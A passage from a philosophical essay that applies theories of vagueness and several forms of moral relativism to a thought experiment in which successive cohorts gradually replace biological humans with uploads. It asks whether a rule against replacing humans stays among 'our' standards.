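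Perceived continuity also doesn't determine whether people want to belong to a larger group. Sani surveyed 80 Scottish students about Scotland and Great Britain, and 90 students in Valencia about Valencia and Spain. Seeing more continuity in their own region was associated with more support for independence among the Scots (a standardised effect of 0.31) but less among the Valencians (−0.24). Sani's explanation is that the Valencians identified more strongly with the larger country, so they saw their region's long history as part of Spain's. Uploads with a strong sense of their own history might likewise see it as part of human history or as a reason to separate from humanity.

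Such feelings are easy to influence. Sani asked 88 students in Valencia to write about how they felt about either their own death or their next important exam. Those who wrote about death then saw Spain as more continuous and identified with it more strongly, and a second experiment with 80 students had the same result. *The presence of the past*, a review of research on ethnic and national identity, concludes that existential threats to a group's identity strengthen the feeling of continuity. Fear that humanity was ending might itself change how much continuity people saw between themselves and their successors.

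### Whose recognition counts?

Suppose a relativist holds that successors belong to our community if and only if we recognise them as one of us. Psychological findings about whom we recognise would then be direct evidence of who belongs. If people reliably accepted uploads who kept their moral character and rejected biological humans who had lost theirs, the relativist would have to conclude that moral character matters more for membership than having a human body.

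But no survey can establish that recognition makes someone a member, or whose recognition counts. Many people in England today think of King Alfred's subjects as their own people, but Alfred's subjects might have seen them as godless foreigners with an unintelligible language. Likewise, members of cohort 100 might see us as their people even if we didn't see them as ours. To say that only our recognition matters, the relativist must already know who "we" are, so the argument is circular again.

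The relativist might answer that "we" are present humans and that only considered recognition counts, so a few minutes spent writing about death would make no difference. This resembles Lewis's appeal to what we would value under ideal conditions. The restriction is sensible, but it makes the existing studies less useful, because they record quick reactions to short descriptions from people who had never lived alongside uploads.

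Whether people recognize successors as "us" after reflection may still depend on moral standards. People tend to think that morally good changes, but not bad ones, bring out someone's true self. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self* records Lee and Feldman's 2025 replication of this finding. In one version of the task, whether the change was good or bad accounted for about 20% of the variation in judgments not explained by other factors, compared with 39% in the original study.

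If people judge communities in the same way, whether they recognise their successors will depend partly on whether they approve of them. An abolitionist could say that ending slavery made his country more truly itself, while a slaveholder could complain that it was no longer the country he knew. In cohort 60, where 30% still support rule N, the two sides could agree about everything that has happened since cohort 0 and still disagree about whether they belong to the same people as cohort 0.

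## If membership is vague, is the verdict on replacement indeterminate?

Cohort 50 is halfway along the chain. Artificial parts do half of its members' thinking, and 40% of the members support rule N, the rule against replacing humans. A relativist who knew all this, and had decided whether belonging depends on upbringing, resemblance or some mixture, might still be unable to say whether cohort 50 is part of "us".

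The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes two kinds of borderline case. In a relative borderline case, one method of answering the question fails but another might succeed. For example, detectives sometimes couldn't tell which of two identical twins had committed a murder until they learned that twins have different fingerprints. In an absolute borderline case, such as whether cutting one head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him, no method would succeed. Absolute cases often involve unfamiliar situations, because speakers have never needed to develop criteria for them. Cohort 50 fits this description well, but we should be careful, because a question can sound unanswerable and still have an answer. For example, it may seem that nobody could say where a snake's tail begins, but it begins where the ribs end.

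If cohort 50 really is an absolute borderline case, the claim that replacing humans is wrong may be just as unsettled, since its truth depends on the standards of "us". Whether this follows depends partly on what vagueness is. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, counts supervaluationism, the degree theory of truth and the epistemic theory among the most popular accounts. (On some other accounts, the line shifts with the person judging.)

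### A community with a movable end

To compare these theories, we need a community whose boundary can move while everything else stays the same. Let it consist of every cohort from 0 to *m*. All cohorts are the same size, and each person counts once, whether living or dead. A rule is among the community's standards if more than half of its members accept it.

Support for rule N falls evenly from 90% in cohort 0 to (90 − *m*)% in cohort *m*, so the average is halfway between the two:

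> Support for N in the whole community = (90 + 90 − *m*)/2 = (90 − *m*/2)%, for *m* up to 90.

| Last cohort included (*m*) | Support in that cohort | Support in the whole community | Is "replacing humans is wrong" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 80% | Yes |
| 40 | 50% | 70% | Yes |
| 60 | 30% | 60% | Yes |
| 79 | 11% | 50.5% | Yes |
| 80 | 10% | 50% | No |
| 90 | 0% | 45% | No |

Rule N has a majority only if *m* is below 80. It keeps that majority long after most people in the newest cohorts have turned against it, because the earlier cohorts supported it so strongly.

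The end of the community might be vague in either of two ways. It might be reasonable to end it at any cohort from 20 to 60 but nowhere else (the early range), or at any cohort from 60 to 90 (the late range).

### A line that nobody can find

Epistemicists think that every vague word has a sharp boundary and that vagueness is our ignorance of where it lies. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, explains that on this view there only seems to be a region of borderline cases between the bald and the non-bald. "Cohort 50 is one of us" is therefore either true or false. It is true if the last cohort to belong is 53, for example, and false if the last is 47.

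The best-known epistemicist, Timothy Williamson, explains our ignorance by a margin for error. A belief that is right only by luck isn't knowledge. Suppose the last cohort to belong is 53, and a historian believes that cohort 53 belongs. She is right, but if people had used the word "us" slightly differently, the line would have fallen after cohort 52 and she would have held the same belief wrongly, so she doesn't know that cohort 53 belongs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson thinks that where such a line falls depends on the habits of many speakers and is as hard to predict as the weather in the distant future.

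The same reasoning does much less to rule out knowing the verdict. With the line at 53, support for rule N is 63.5%, and it would stay well above half if the line moved by a few cohorts. The historian can therefore know that replacing humans is wrong by our standards without knowing where "we" end. But if the line is at 79, support is 50.5%, and adding one more cohort would end the majority, so nobody can know the verdict even though it is true.

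For an epistemicist, vague membership never makes the verdict indeterminate. In the early range, we can know the verdict, because rule N has a majority wherever the line is. In the late range, one verdict is correct, but we can't discover which. Someone who thought all 31 possible lines equally likely should be about 65% confident that replacing humans is wrong, since it is wrong on 20 of them.

The main problem with epistemicism is that the hidden line is hard to believe in. People use "us" loosely, so it is unclear how their usage could put the line at cohort 53 rather than cohort 54. Williamson's answer is partly that a claim is false if nothing makes it true. So if nothing makes "cohort 50 is one of us" true, cohort 50 doesn't belong. But the same rule would seem to imply that cohort 50 does belong if we started with "cohort 50 is an outsider" and nothing made that true either. An epistemicist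 can reply that "outsider" just means "not one of us", but still needs a reason to apply the rule to "us" first rather than to "outsider".

The philosopher Hartry Field similarly objects that a rational man can't fear he has just passed the threshold of old age. Likewise, it would be odd for someone in cohort 54 to worry that her parents' cohort was the last to belong. The epistemicist can answer with a series of bets. Suppose we bet, for each cohort from 0 to 99, that it is not the last to belong. If we won all 100 bets, cohort 100 would belong too, but we agreed that it doesn't. So we must lose one bet, even if nobody can tell which.

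Epistemicism also poses a particular problem for relativists. Moral objectivists are used to the idea that we may be unable to know some moral truths. But relativists think a community's own standards make moral claims true. On that view, it is strange to suppose that its members could know every opinion anyone had ever held, and every event in their history, and still be unable to know whether their own standards forbid replacing humans.

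### Every acceptable line at once

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, treats vagueness as a gap in meaning, which more knowledge would not fill. He invents the word "nice" and gives it two rules: numbers above 15 are nice, and numbers below 13 are not. Neither rule covers 14, so "14 is nice" is neither true nor false. Speakers could complete the meaning either way without breaking the rules they already have.

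Fine applies this idea to vague words in general. On his theory, now called supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making the language completely precise, false if it is false on every such way, and otherwise neither. For "us", an admissible boundary is a precise line that respects all the clear cases. In the early range, cohort 50 counts as one of us on the 11 boundaries from 50 to 60 but not on the 30 boundaries from 20 to 49, so "Cohort 50 is one of us" is neither true nor false.

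Fine's main argument for this approach concerns logical connections between vague claims. Suppose a blob is borderline between pink and red, and also borderline small. "The blob is pink and small" is unsettled, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of sharpening the two colour words makes both apply to it. The parts of both claims are equally unsettled, so the difference depends on how the words could be made precise together. Similarly, it may be unsettled whether cohort 50 belongs and whether cohort 51 does, but "cohort 51 belongs and cohort 50 doesn't" is false wherever we draw the boundary.

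Supervaluationism also has an answer to the inheritance argument. On this view, the argument's second premise, that if one cohort is us then so is the next, is false, because every admissible boundary has a last cohort inside it. But that last cohort differs from boundary to boundary, so it isn't true of any particular cohort that membership ends there.

Many critics object that a supervaluationist accepts that there is a last cohort of us, then seems to take this back by adding that there is no sharp line. She also has to accept that "either replacing humans is wrong or it isn't" can be true when neither half is true. Fine concedes that this is counterintuitive, but thinks an adequate account of cases like the blob requires it.

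Under supervaluationism, a claim can fail to be true without being false. So someone who shows that "replacing humans is wrong" is not true by our standards can't conclude from this alone that replacing humans is permissible.

### When vagueness reaches the verdict

In the early range, support for rule N is between 60% and 80% on all 41 admissible boundaries. "Replacing humans is wrong" is therefore true, even though it is vague who "we" are and neither true nor false that cohort 50 is one of us. Towards the end of the range, most people whose membership is unclear oppose the rule, but there are too few of them to outvote everyone else.

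In the late range, support falls from 60% to 45%. Rule N has a majority on the 20 boundaries from 60 to 79 but not on the 11 from 80 to 90, so the verdict is indeterminate. Every admissible boundary in this range includes cohort 50, so cohort 50 is clearly a member. Cohort 50's membership can therefore be settled when the verdict is not, and vice versa.

More generally:

> Vague membership makes a verdict indeterminate only when admissible groups differ in their standards on that question.

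Let A be the set of admissible boundaries, and let V(*m*) be true if a community ending at cohort *m* forbids replacing humans. The verdict that replacement is forbidden is true if V(*m*) is true for every *m* in A, false if it is true for none, and indeterminate otherwise. Membership is vague whenever A contains more than one boundary, but V can still have the same value at all of them.

In the variant of the chain where only bodies change, support for rule N is 90% in every cohort, so it is 90% in every community we could form from them. The verdict would be determinate even if the admissible boundaries ran from cohort 0 to cohort 100. In the variant where only values change, support is the same as in the main chain, so the same two ranges of boundaries would give the same two results.

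Differences of opinion between clear members and borderline cases don't make the verdict indeterminate either, unless counting the borderline cases changes the outcome. In the village that debates care homes, counting the ten summer returners, who all accept care homes, reverses the standard. If there had been only three, the village would have condemned care homes either way, by 52 to 51 if they were counted and by 52 to 48 if they weren't.

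To find how many borderline cases it takes, suppose that C people clearly belong and that a share *c* of them, more than half, accepts a rule. A further B people are borderline cases, and a smaller share *b*, less than half, accepts it. Including all the borderline cases destroys the majority only if

> B × (½ − *b*) ≥ C × (*c* − ½).

In the village, C is 100, *c* is 0.52 and *b* is 0, so four returners produce a tie and five reverse the result. If 90% of the clear members had condemned care homes, a tie would have required 80 returners.

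An epistemicist can also use the condition to identify when not knowing the boundary means not knowing the verdict. The condition also carries over to subvaluationism, which reverses Fine's theory by counting a claim as true if it is true on at least one admissible boundary. A subvaluationist would call the verdict both true and false in the late range, but only true in the early range.

### Which lines are admissible?

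So far, both ranges have had sharp ends, but "admissible" seems vague in the same way as "us". If it is reasonable to end the community at cohort 60, it is hard to see why it would be unreasonable to end it at 61.

Borderline cases can themselves have borderline cases, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Twilight is on the border between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when twilight begins. In Fine's example, Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man, and James, who has slightly fewer hairs, may be a borderline case of a borderline case.

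Higher-order vagueness doesn't always affect the verdict. Suppose the admissible boundaries start at 20 and it is unclear where between 60 and 70 they stop. Replacing humans is still wrong on all of them, because every candidate is below 80. But suppose it is unclear whether they stop at 75 or at 85. The verdict that replacement is wrong is true if they stop at 75 and indeterminate if they stop at 85. It is then indeterminate whether the verdict is indeterminate, so a relativist can't even say that the question has no answer.

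Fine represents this by adding levels, replacing the single set of admissible boundaries with a set of candidate sets, then a set of sets of those, and so on. One way to stop the regress is to treat anything at all like a borderline case as a clear borderline case. If some boundaries up to 85 are even arguably admissible, we would then count them all as admissible, and the verdict would be indeterminate. Without such a rule, Fine thinks, what our language means would itself be an intrinsically vague fact. He admits that we seem to have no intuitions beyond two or three levels.

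Some philosophers doubt that higher-order vagueness exists. Ordinary speakers rarely talk about borderline borderline cases, although this may be only because such phrases are confusing. *Higher Order Vagueness*, a doctoral thesis, argues that paradoxes threaten the idea of higher-order vagueness, and concludes that vague terms have no correct semantics. If that is right, a relativist can't expect a theory of meaning to provide a definitive list of the admissible boundaries of "us".

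Epistemicists avoid part of this problem because they think only one boundary is correct. But they also need to explain what it means for a claim to be *definitely* true. According to *Can vagueness cut out at any order*, Williamson designed a framework that epistemicists and their rivals can both use, in which a claim is definitely true at a point if it is true at every point accessible from it. The two camps disagree about what makes a point accessible. For the epistemicist, a vague range of "reasonable" lines makes it unclear how much we know, but it doesn't make the correct verdict any less definite.

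Fine later changed his mind about borderline cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his 2020 account compares them to the bubble in a spirit level, which can move but not disappear. Someone who judged all 101 cohorts in order would have to suspend judgment somewhere, but she would not have to do so at any particular cohort. Cohort 50 is therefore borderline only relative to a range of cases, not in itself. On this account, it was a mistake to eliminate borderline cases by making every line precise, so a relativist who accepted the account would need another way to get from the chain to a verdict. Williamson objects that the new theory's logic rules out too many innocent inferences.

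### Belonging by degrees

Membership seems to fade gradually, so that cohort 10 is more fully one of us than cohort 50. According to degree theories, this is literally true, and claims can be partly true. The most popular version measures truth on a scale from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* (2008) that an accurate theory of vagueness must involve degrees of truth.

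Smith bases his theory on a principle of closeness. Weatherson (2004) reports the principle in *Three Objections to Smith on Vagueness*: a word is vague if and only if two things that are very similar in the relevant respects are also very similar in how true it is to apply the word to them. Cobreros et al. point out that closeness is weaker than the tolerance principle it replaces. Closeness allows "this cohort is us" to be very slightly less true of each cohort than of the one before.

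Suppose the degree of membership in "us" falls evenly from 1 in cohort 0 to 0 in cohort 100, so cohort 50 is one of us to degree 0.5. Under a common rule for "if", a conditional falls short of full truth by the drop in truth from its first part to its second. "If cohort 37 is us, then cohort 38 is us" is then true to degree 0.99, as is every other step of the inheritance argument. Each step is persuasive because it is almost completely true, but the argument fails because the small losses add up over a hundred steps, leading from a completely true premise to a completely false conclusion.

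We could apply degrees of membership to the verdict by weighting each person's opinion by how fully they belong. If each of the village's ten summer returners is a villager to degree 0.3, together they count as three people, and the village condemns care homes by 52 to 51. At degree 0.5 they count as five, and the village accepts care homes by 53 to 52. At 0.4 there is a tie.

For the chain, let *d*ₖ be the degree to which cohort *k* belongs and *s*ₖ the support for rule N in that cohort. Then

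> Weighted support = (*d*₀*s*₀ + *d*₁*s*₁ + … + *d*₁₀₀*s*₁₀₀) / (*d*₀ + *d*₁ + … + *d*₁₀₀).

The result depends on how membership fades:

| Degree of membership | Weighted support for N | Majority? |
|---|---|---|
| Falls evenly from 1 at cohort 0 to 0 at cohort 100 | 57.0% | Yes |
| 1 up to cohort 20, then falls evenly to 0 at cohort 61 | 68.3% | Yes |
| 1 up to cohort 60, then falls evenly to 0 at cohort 91 | 52.0% | Yes |
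| 1 up to cohort 75, then falls evenly to 0 at cohort 91 | 48.6% | No |

If all 101 cohorts counted fully, support would be 40.5%. Support is higher in the first row because later cohorts, which support the rule less, have less weight.

With weighting, membership comes in degrees but the verdict doesn't, because rule N either has a weighted majority or lacks one. This is compatible with Smith's principle because the principle applies to vague words and "more than half" is precise. But a relativist might want the verdict to come in degrees too. In *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book, Williams (2011) recommends a theory that combines degrees with supervaluationism. In a simple version, a claim's degree of truth is the share of admissible boundaries on which it is true. If all 31 boundaries in the late range count equally, "replacing humans is wrong" is true to degree 20/31, or about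 0.65.

This is the same number as the epistemicist's 65% confidence, which expresses uncertainty about a hidden fact. The degree theorist instead thinks the claim is partly true and there is nothing further to find out.

The obvious complaint about degrees is that they are too precise. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) argues that any theory that measures truth on the full scale from 0 to 1 faces this problem. Fermüller (2010), in a review of Smith's book *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, gives the example of Peter, who is rather nice. Nobody could defend the claim that Peter is nice to degree 0.873. Such differences matter in the village, which condemns care homes if each returner is a villager to degree 0.39 but accepts them if the degree is 0.41.

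Smith answers that language allows a range of acceptable assignments of degrees, none of which is uniquely correct. This is sensible, but it brings indeterminacy back. If some acceptable assignments put the returners at 0.35 and others put them at 0.45, there is no fact about what the village's standard is. In the chain, the verdict is also indeterminate if the last two rows of the table are both acceptable. Vague membership still affects the verdict under the same condition as before, with acceptable assignments of degrees in place of admissible boundaries.

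A second difficulty concerns claims with several parts. On the usual rules, "A and B" is only as true as the less true of its parts, and "not A" is as true as A is false. If cohort 50 is one of us to degree 0.5, then "cohort 50 is one of us and cohort 50 is not one of us" is half true, even though it is a contradiction. Fine uses his example of the pink and red blob partly against theories of this kind. Smith (2017), in *Undead argument*, replies that philosophers have already rebutted such objections several times.

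Smith also keeps classical logic by letting us assert a claim if it is true to at least degree 0.5, but reason from it only if its degree is above 0.5. A contradiction never gets above 0.5, so we can never reason from one. Williams objects that Smith also wants our confidence in a claim to match its degree of truth, so we would have to be half confident of a contradiction that, according to logic, we should reject completely. Williams finds it implausible that any explicit contradiction deserves that much confidence.

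Membership may also not fit on a single scale. Weatherson notes that only height matters to whether someone is tall. But belonging to a community can depend on upbringing, values, social ties and bodily make-up, and Fine doubts that degrees of truth make much sense for words with many dimensions, such as "chair" and "game". The main chain makes this easy to overlook because bodies and values change together. If we compare cohort 50 in the variant where only bodies change with cohort 50 in the variant where only values change, it isn't obvious that either belongs more than the other, or that they belong equally.

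### Changing how the community decides

The verdict depends as much on the size of the majority required as on the boundary. Suppose a rule is one of the community's standards only if two-thirds of the members support it. Rule N then qualifies only if *m* is 46 or less. In the early range, the verdict becomes indeterminate, because some boundaries are below 46 and others above it. In the late range, support is never more than 60%, so replacing humans is determinately not wrong. This reverses which range has a determinate verdict, although nobody's opinion or membership has changed.

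| How the community sets its standards | Early range (20–60) | Late range (60–90) |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of all members accept a rule | Wrong | Indeterminate |
| At least two-thirds of all members accept it | Indeterminate | Not wrong |
| An old rule stands until 60% of all members reject it | Wrong | Wrong |
| More than half of the latest cohort accepts it | Indeterminate | Not wrong |

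In the last row, past cohorts no longer count. The verdict is then more sensitive to drift, because rule N loses its majority in the latest cohort at *m* = 40 instead of *m* = 80. Someone who thinks only living members set a community's standards will therefore reach indeterminacy, or a permissive verdict, much earlier.

Cohort size also affects the verdict, unless every cohort gets equal weight. If each cohort were 5% larger than the one before, perhaps because uploads were easy to copy, rule N would lose its majority among all members at *m* = 57. The verdict would then be indeterminate even in the early range, without anyone becoming more hostile to rule N or the boundary of "us" becoming any vaguer.

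Real communities rarely have exact voting rules for morality. If "the community accepts this rule" could mean anything from a bare majority to two-thirds, the verdict might be indeterminate even if the boundary of "us" is sharp. Suppose the community definitely ends at cohort 50. Support for rule N is then 65%, which is enough if acceptance takes a bare majority but too little if it takes two-thirds.

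The words in rule N can also be vague. "Human" might share its boundary with "us", so that moving one moves the other, as with Fine's two colour words. In the early range, replacing humans is then wrong on every admissible boundary, but when replacement happens depends on the boundary. The members of cohort 40 are replacements if humans end at cohort 30, but not if humans end at cohort 50. People in cohort 39 raising cohort 40 could therefore know that replacing humans is wrong while it remained unsettled whether they were doing so.

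## Does the answer depend on who is judging, and when?

A woman in cohort 0 says that it would be wrong for cohort 50 to let humans be replaced. A historian in cohort 90 later reads her remark and wonders whether it is true. A group relativist could answer by the standards of the woman's group, cohort 50's group or the historian's group. Philosophers have developed versions of all three answers, and the vague boundary of "us" causes trouble at a different point in each.

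### A group that moves along the chain

People seldom use "us" for everyone since the beginning. A speaker in cohort 50 might mean her own cohort and the *w* cohorts before it, because those people raised her, or raised the people who did. Rule N, the rule against replacing humans, has 40% support in her own cohort and one percentage point more in each earlier one, so

> Support for N among "us" = (40 + *w*/2)%.

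Rule N has majority support only if *w* is above 20. If *w* is 10, support is 45%, so her group's standards permit replacing humans. If *w* is 40, support is 60%, so they forbid it. If her use of "us" doesn't determine which value from 10 to 40 is correct, then "replacing humans is wrong" is indeterminate when she says it. If she means only her own cohort, *w* is 0 and the claim is false.

For a speaker in any cohort *k* up to 90, support is (90 − *k* + *w*/2)%. With *w* still vague between 10 and 40, the claim is indeterminate only for speakers in cohorts 45 to 59:

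| Speaker's cohort | Support if *w* = 10 | Support if *w* = 40 | "Replacing humans is wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 51% | 66% | True |
| 45 | 50% | 65% | Indeterminate |
| 50 | 45% | 60% | Indeterminate |
| 59 | 36% | 51% | Indeterminate |
| 60 | 35% | 50% | False |

The woman's remark about cohort 50 therefore gets a different answer from each group. (Her own group is just cohort 0, because the chain has no earlier cohorts.)

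| Whose group counts? | Support for N | Is the remark true? |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's (cohort 0) | 90% | Yes |
| The agents' (cohort 50) | 45% to 60% | Indeterminate |
| The assessor's (cohort 90) | 5% to 20% | No |

### The speaker's group

*Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement* (Dreier, 2009) describes indexical relativism, the view that "wrong" works rather like "I" or "yesterday". Everybody follows the same rule for using "I", but the claim expressed by "I live in New York" depends on who says it. Likewise, the property that "wrong" refers to depends on the speaker. In the simplest version, the speaker's own moral system determines that property. A group relativist would use the standards of the speaker's group instead.

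Dreier's earlier article *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990) supports such a view by appeal to internalism, the thesis that nobody can accept a moral judgment without having a motivating reason. Internalism is easy to explain if "wrong" refers to the speaker's own outlook. The argument gives less support to a version in which "wrong" refers to the outlook of the speaker's group. Someone in cohort 30 who sees nothing wrong with replacing humans could correctly report that her group forbids it without feeling any reluctance to do it.

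The content of an indexical sentence depends on the occasion on which someone utters it. If a man says on Tuesday that it rained yesterday, Wednesday's weather doesn't affect whether he is right. So when a person today says that replacing humans is wrong, later changes in opinion don't affect whether she is right, even if the replacement would take centuries. Only the present boundary of "us" matters for her claim. Its borderline cases include infants, people with severe dementia and perhaps a chatbot that has advised a family for years. But 90% of the clear members support rule N, so only a huge number of borderline opponents could remove its majority. Only AI systems, which people can copy cheaply, seem likely to reach such numbers, if a relativist counted them at all.

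The problem is worse for a speaker in cohort 50, because the part of the chain where it is unclear who counts as "us" comes immediately before her. A present speaker also faces the problem if she uses "we" for a community that includes whoever comes after us.

### Conversations about an unclear "we"

An old worry about indexical relativism is that it makes people talk past each other when they think they disagree. In Dreier's example, he phones his wife to ask about a tax form. She is sure it is "not here", and he concludes that it must be "here". They agree, because each means a different place by "here". But people in slightly different places can disagree about whether something is "here" if their conversation picks out an area where the two places overlap.

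Overlap could also explain how some disagreements about "us" are real. Let *w* be 10. The group of a speaker in cohort 42 then runs from cohort 32 to 42, and 53% of it supports rule N. The group of a speaker in cohort 50 runs from cohort 40 to 50, and 45% of it does. If each speaker means their own group, both can be right. If "us" means the cohorts that belong to both groups, 40 to 42, support is 49% and the speaker from cohort 50 is right. But if the second speaker lived in cohort 53, the two groups would not overlap. Overlap therefore can't explain how someone in cohort 0 could disagree with someone in cohort 100, and Dreier himself thinks that all such defences leave part of the problem unsolved.

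People can also talk usefully without settling who "we" are. Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies propose something similar for the word "might" in "Might Made Right" (2011). Suppose a woman and her friend are looking for her keys, and she says, "They might be in the car." She could mean that this is consistent with what she knows, or with what the two of them know between them. Von Fintel and Gillies suggest that she speaks in a cloud of contexts, each of which would give her remark a definite meaning, and that she puts all of these meanings into play at once. She may speak if she could properly assert at least one of them, and her friend may respond to the strongest one that he has an opinion about.

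A speaker in cohort 50 who calls replacing humans wrong could likewise defend herself by pointing to the last 40 cohorts, and a neighbour could object that most people in the last ten disagree. Both would learn something, although neither began with a precise group in mind. With "might", however, one reading is stronger than the other, because whatever fits everything the two friends know also fits what the woman alone knows. The standards of a large group don't imply those of a smaller one, so it is unclear which reading the neighbour should answer. The speaker could also have pointed to the last ten cohorts and said, with equal right, that replacing humans is permissible. Being entitled to say either doesn't tell her which claim is true.

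Jeffrey King argues in *Felicitous Underspecification* (2021) that the use of a context-sensitive word can be acceptable even when the context doesn't give it a unique meaning. When a diner says "We had a wonderful evening", nobody asks whether she includes the couple who left before dessert. It starts to matter when the group has to split the bill. Similarly, people in the early cohorts could keep saying "We don't want to be replaced" for generations without deciding whether "we" includes a neighbour whose brain is mostly artificial. They would have to decide once the opinions of such neighbours could change which view has a majority.

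### The agent's group

In *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish edition of a 1975 essay, Harman (2015) restricts his relativism to "inner judgments", which are judgments that someone ought or ought not to do something, or was right or wrong to do it. Such a judgment implies that the agent has reasons to act, and that the speaker endorses those reasons and expects the audience to endorse them too. Harman imagines intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth and care nothing for human life. They have no reason to avoid an action just because it would hurt us. We would call them terrible enemies and fight them, but Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to attack us. He takes the same view of a contented employee of a murder company who was raised to despise outsiders.

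Harman writes an inner judgment as Ought(*A*, *D*, *C*, *M*). It means roughly that agent *A* has the best reasons to do *D*, given the motivating attitudes *M* and the considerations *C*. He suggests that these attitudes are intentions to keep to the implicit agreement on which he bases morality, as long as others intend to do so too.

In his 1978 essay Harman adds that it is always a misuse of language to judge an agent by a morality the agent doesn't accept. Nobody in cohort 90 accepts rule N, so the woman in cohort 0 can't properly say that it is wrong of them to replace the last humans. She can still say that it is a terrible thing to happen, because Harman's thesis doesn't cover such judgments.

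Strictly applied, this version hardly needs a group boundary, because we can ask whether a rule binds each agent separately. If cohort 50 has 100 members, rule N binds the 40 who accept it. It may also bind some of the other 60, since Harman thinks a moral demand also applies to people who reject it only through ignorance, bad reasoning or another non-moral defect. If 15 of those 60 reject rule N only because they falsely believe a disease is about to kill all the remaining humans, the rule binds 55 people.

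What counts as accepting a rule is now the vague part. Harman counts habits and dispositions as intentions in a broad sense, so a man who has never thought about rule N, but feels uneasy whenever a neighbour has another part of her brain replaced, may be a borderline case of accepting it. In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, Harman says that a moral framework applies to a person who has strong reasons to adhere to its demands, and "strong" is vague too.

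An agent can also accept more than one morality. Harman's example is Sophocles' Antigone, who must choose between burying her brother and obeying the king. A nurse in cohort 50 might accept both her family's morality, which forbids replacing humans, and her profession's, which permits it. Two people could then judge her in opposite ways and both be right, even if neither morality were vague.

Harman's discussion of slavery bears on judgments between distant cohorts. He compares two societies with hereditary slavery. In the first, the shared moral understanding contains principles that count against slavery, and in the second it doesn't. We can say that slaveholders in the first society ought to have freed their slaves, because they share the relevant principles with us. Such a judgment becomes less appropriate the harder it is for us to see our own moral understanding as a later stage of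 the other society's. The same should be true when cohort 0 judges its successors instead of its predecessors. "They ought not to do this" would be natural about most people in cohort 10 and out of place about cohort 90, with no particular cohort at which it stopped being appropriate. Vagueness then affects whether we can make the judgment, as well as whether it is true.

Awkwardly, rule N then binds mainly the people who accept it, who are the least likely to break it. A cohort could free its descendants from the rule by raising them not to care about it. Harman could reply that the agreement in cohort 0 may also forbid raising children that way. But that prohibition, too, would bind later parents only as long as they accepted it.

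### The assessor's group

*Making Sense of Relative Truth* (MacFarlane 2005) defends a form of relativism in which the truth of a claim can vary with the context of the person assessing it, as well as the context of the person making it. In a later book, MacFarlane treats this dependence on the assessor as the interesting dividing line between theories. To count as relativist on his account, a theory must allow a claim's truth to change when the assessor changes, and not just make it depend on somebody's standards.

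Dreier explains the idea by comparing it with time. "The United States has a black President" was true when he wrote in 2009, but would have been false two centuries earlier. If the sentence expresses the same claim at both times, that claim is true or false only once we supply a date. For MacFarlane's kind of relativist, a moral claim is likewise true or false only once we supply an assessor's standards. The woman in cohort 0 and the historian in cohort 90 can consider the same claim, which is true by her standards and false by his.

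In *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?*, Egan (2021) sets out two norms for such claims. A person should assert a claim only if it is true as used and assessed in her present context. She should retract it later if it is false as assessed from her context at that time.

To see how these norms treat a vague group, suppose the woman uploads herself and lives through the whole chain, always counting the current cohort and the *w* before it as her group. In cohort 0 she says that replacing humans is wrong, and she is right to say so. By cohort 60 she has to take it back. From cohort 45 to cohort 59, on the supervaluationist account, the claim is neither true nor false. Read literally, the norms don't require her to retract it, because it isn't false, but they don't allow her to repeat it, because it isn't true. This is less strange than it sounds, since people often hesitate to repeat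 an old opinion they aren't ready to withdraw.

Marques argues in *Relative Correctness* that we can't make sense of such a practice, because rational and sincere speakers are not bound by standards of correctness that vary with the assessor. The woman could object that when she spoke in cohort 0, she made no promise about what a majority would think thousands of years later. MacFarlane's relativist can answer that she has to retract the claim only when it is false by her own group's current standards. That is less demanding than deferring to strangers, but it still requires her to withdraw a claim because other people's opinions have changed.

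Anyone can assess a claim, and each assessor's group may have its own blurred edge, so no assessment is final. This doesn't mean that replacing humans will gradually become permissible. By our present standards, replacing humans is wrong for cohort 90 too, and we can acknowledge that this claim is false from the historian's context without agreeing with him. Dreier notes that we do something similar when we say that a claim would have been true in another situation but isn't.

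A supposed advantage of this version is that it explains disagreement, because the woman accepts the very claim that the historian rejects. Dreier argues that this isn't enough, because two people can take opposite attitudes to the same claim without disagreeing. Someone who rejected "The United States has a black President" in 1809 did not disagree with someone who accepted it in 2009. A relativist therefore needs some further reason to say that the woman and the historian disagree.

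### Claims about one's own position

Egan favours a version of relativism based on self-locating beliefs, which are about where one is in the world rather than what the world is like. For example, a visitor can know every street on a city map and still not know where she is on it. On Egan's account, someone who accepts "Vegemite is tasty" believes that she is disposed to enjoy its taste. He treats values in a similar way to address the problem that people have different dispositions. Someone who accepts that human survival is a value would believe that she has the relevant disposition, and a successor who rejects this would believe that he lacks it.

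How much the vague boundary of "us" matters depends largely on what people are supposed to believe about themselves. If the belief is "I belong to a group that forbids replacing humans", a speaker in cohort 50 may be a borderline member. She could know everything about the cohorts, including every opinion in them, and still have no definite answer to whether she belongs to such a group. If the belief concerns only her own dispositions, she doesn't need to know who "we" are. This avoids the membership problem, but it also turns group relativism into a view about individuals.

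Egan accepts that subjects such as taste and ethics may seem less than fully objective for different reasons. He admits that this worries him, because he has defended the same treatment for many of them. Moral claims may also need more than one treatment. "Human survival is a value" could be a claim about the speaker's own dispositions, while "They ought to stop" depends on what the agents accept. Vagueness about who belongs to "us" might then affect only one of these claims about succession.

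### Lines that move with the judge

In all these versions, the judge helps select the group. On contextualist theories of vagueness, the judge can also shift the boundary of a group that everyone has already identified.

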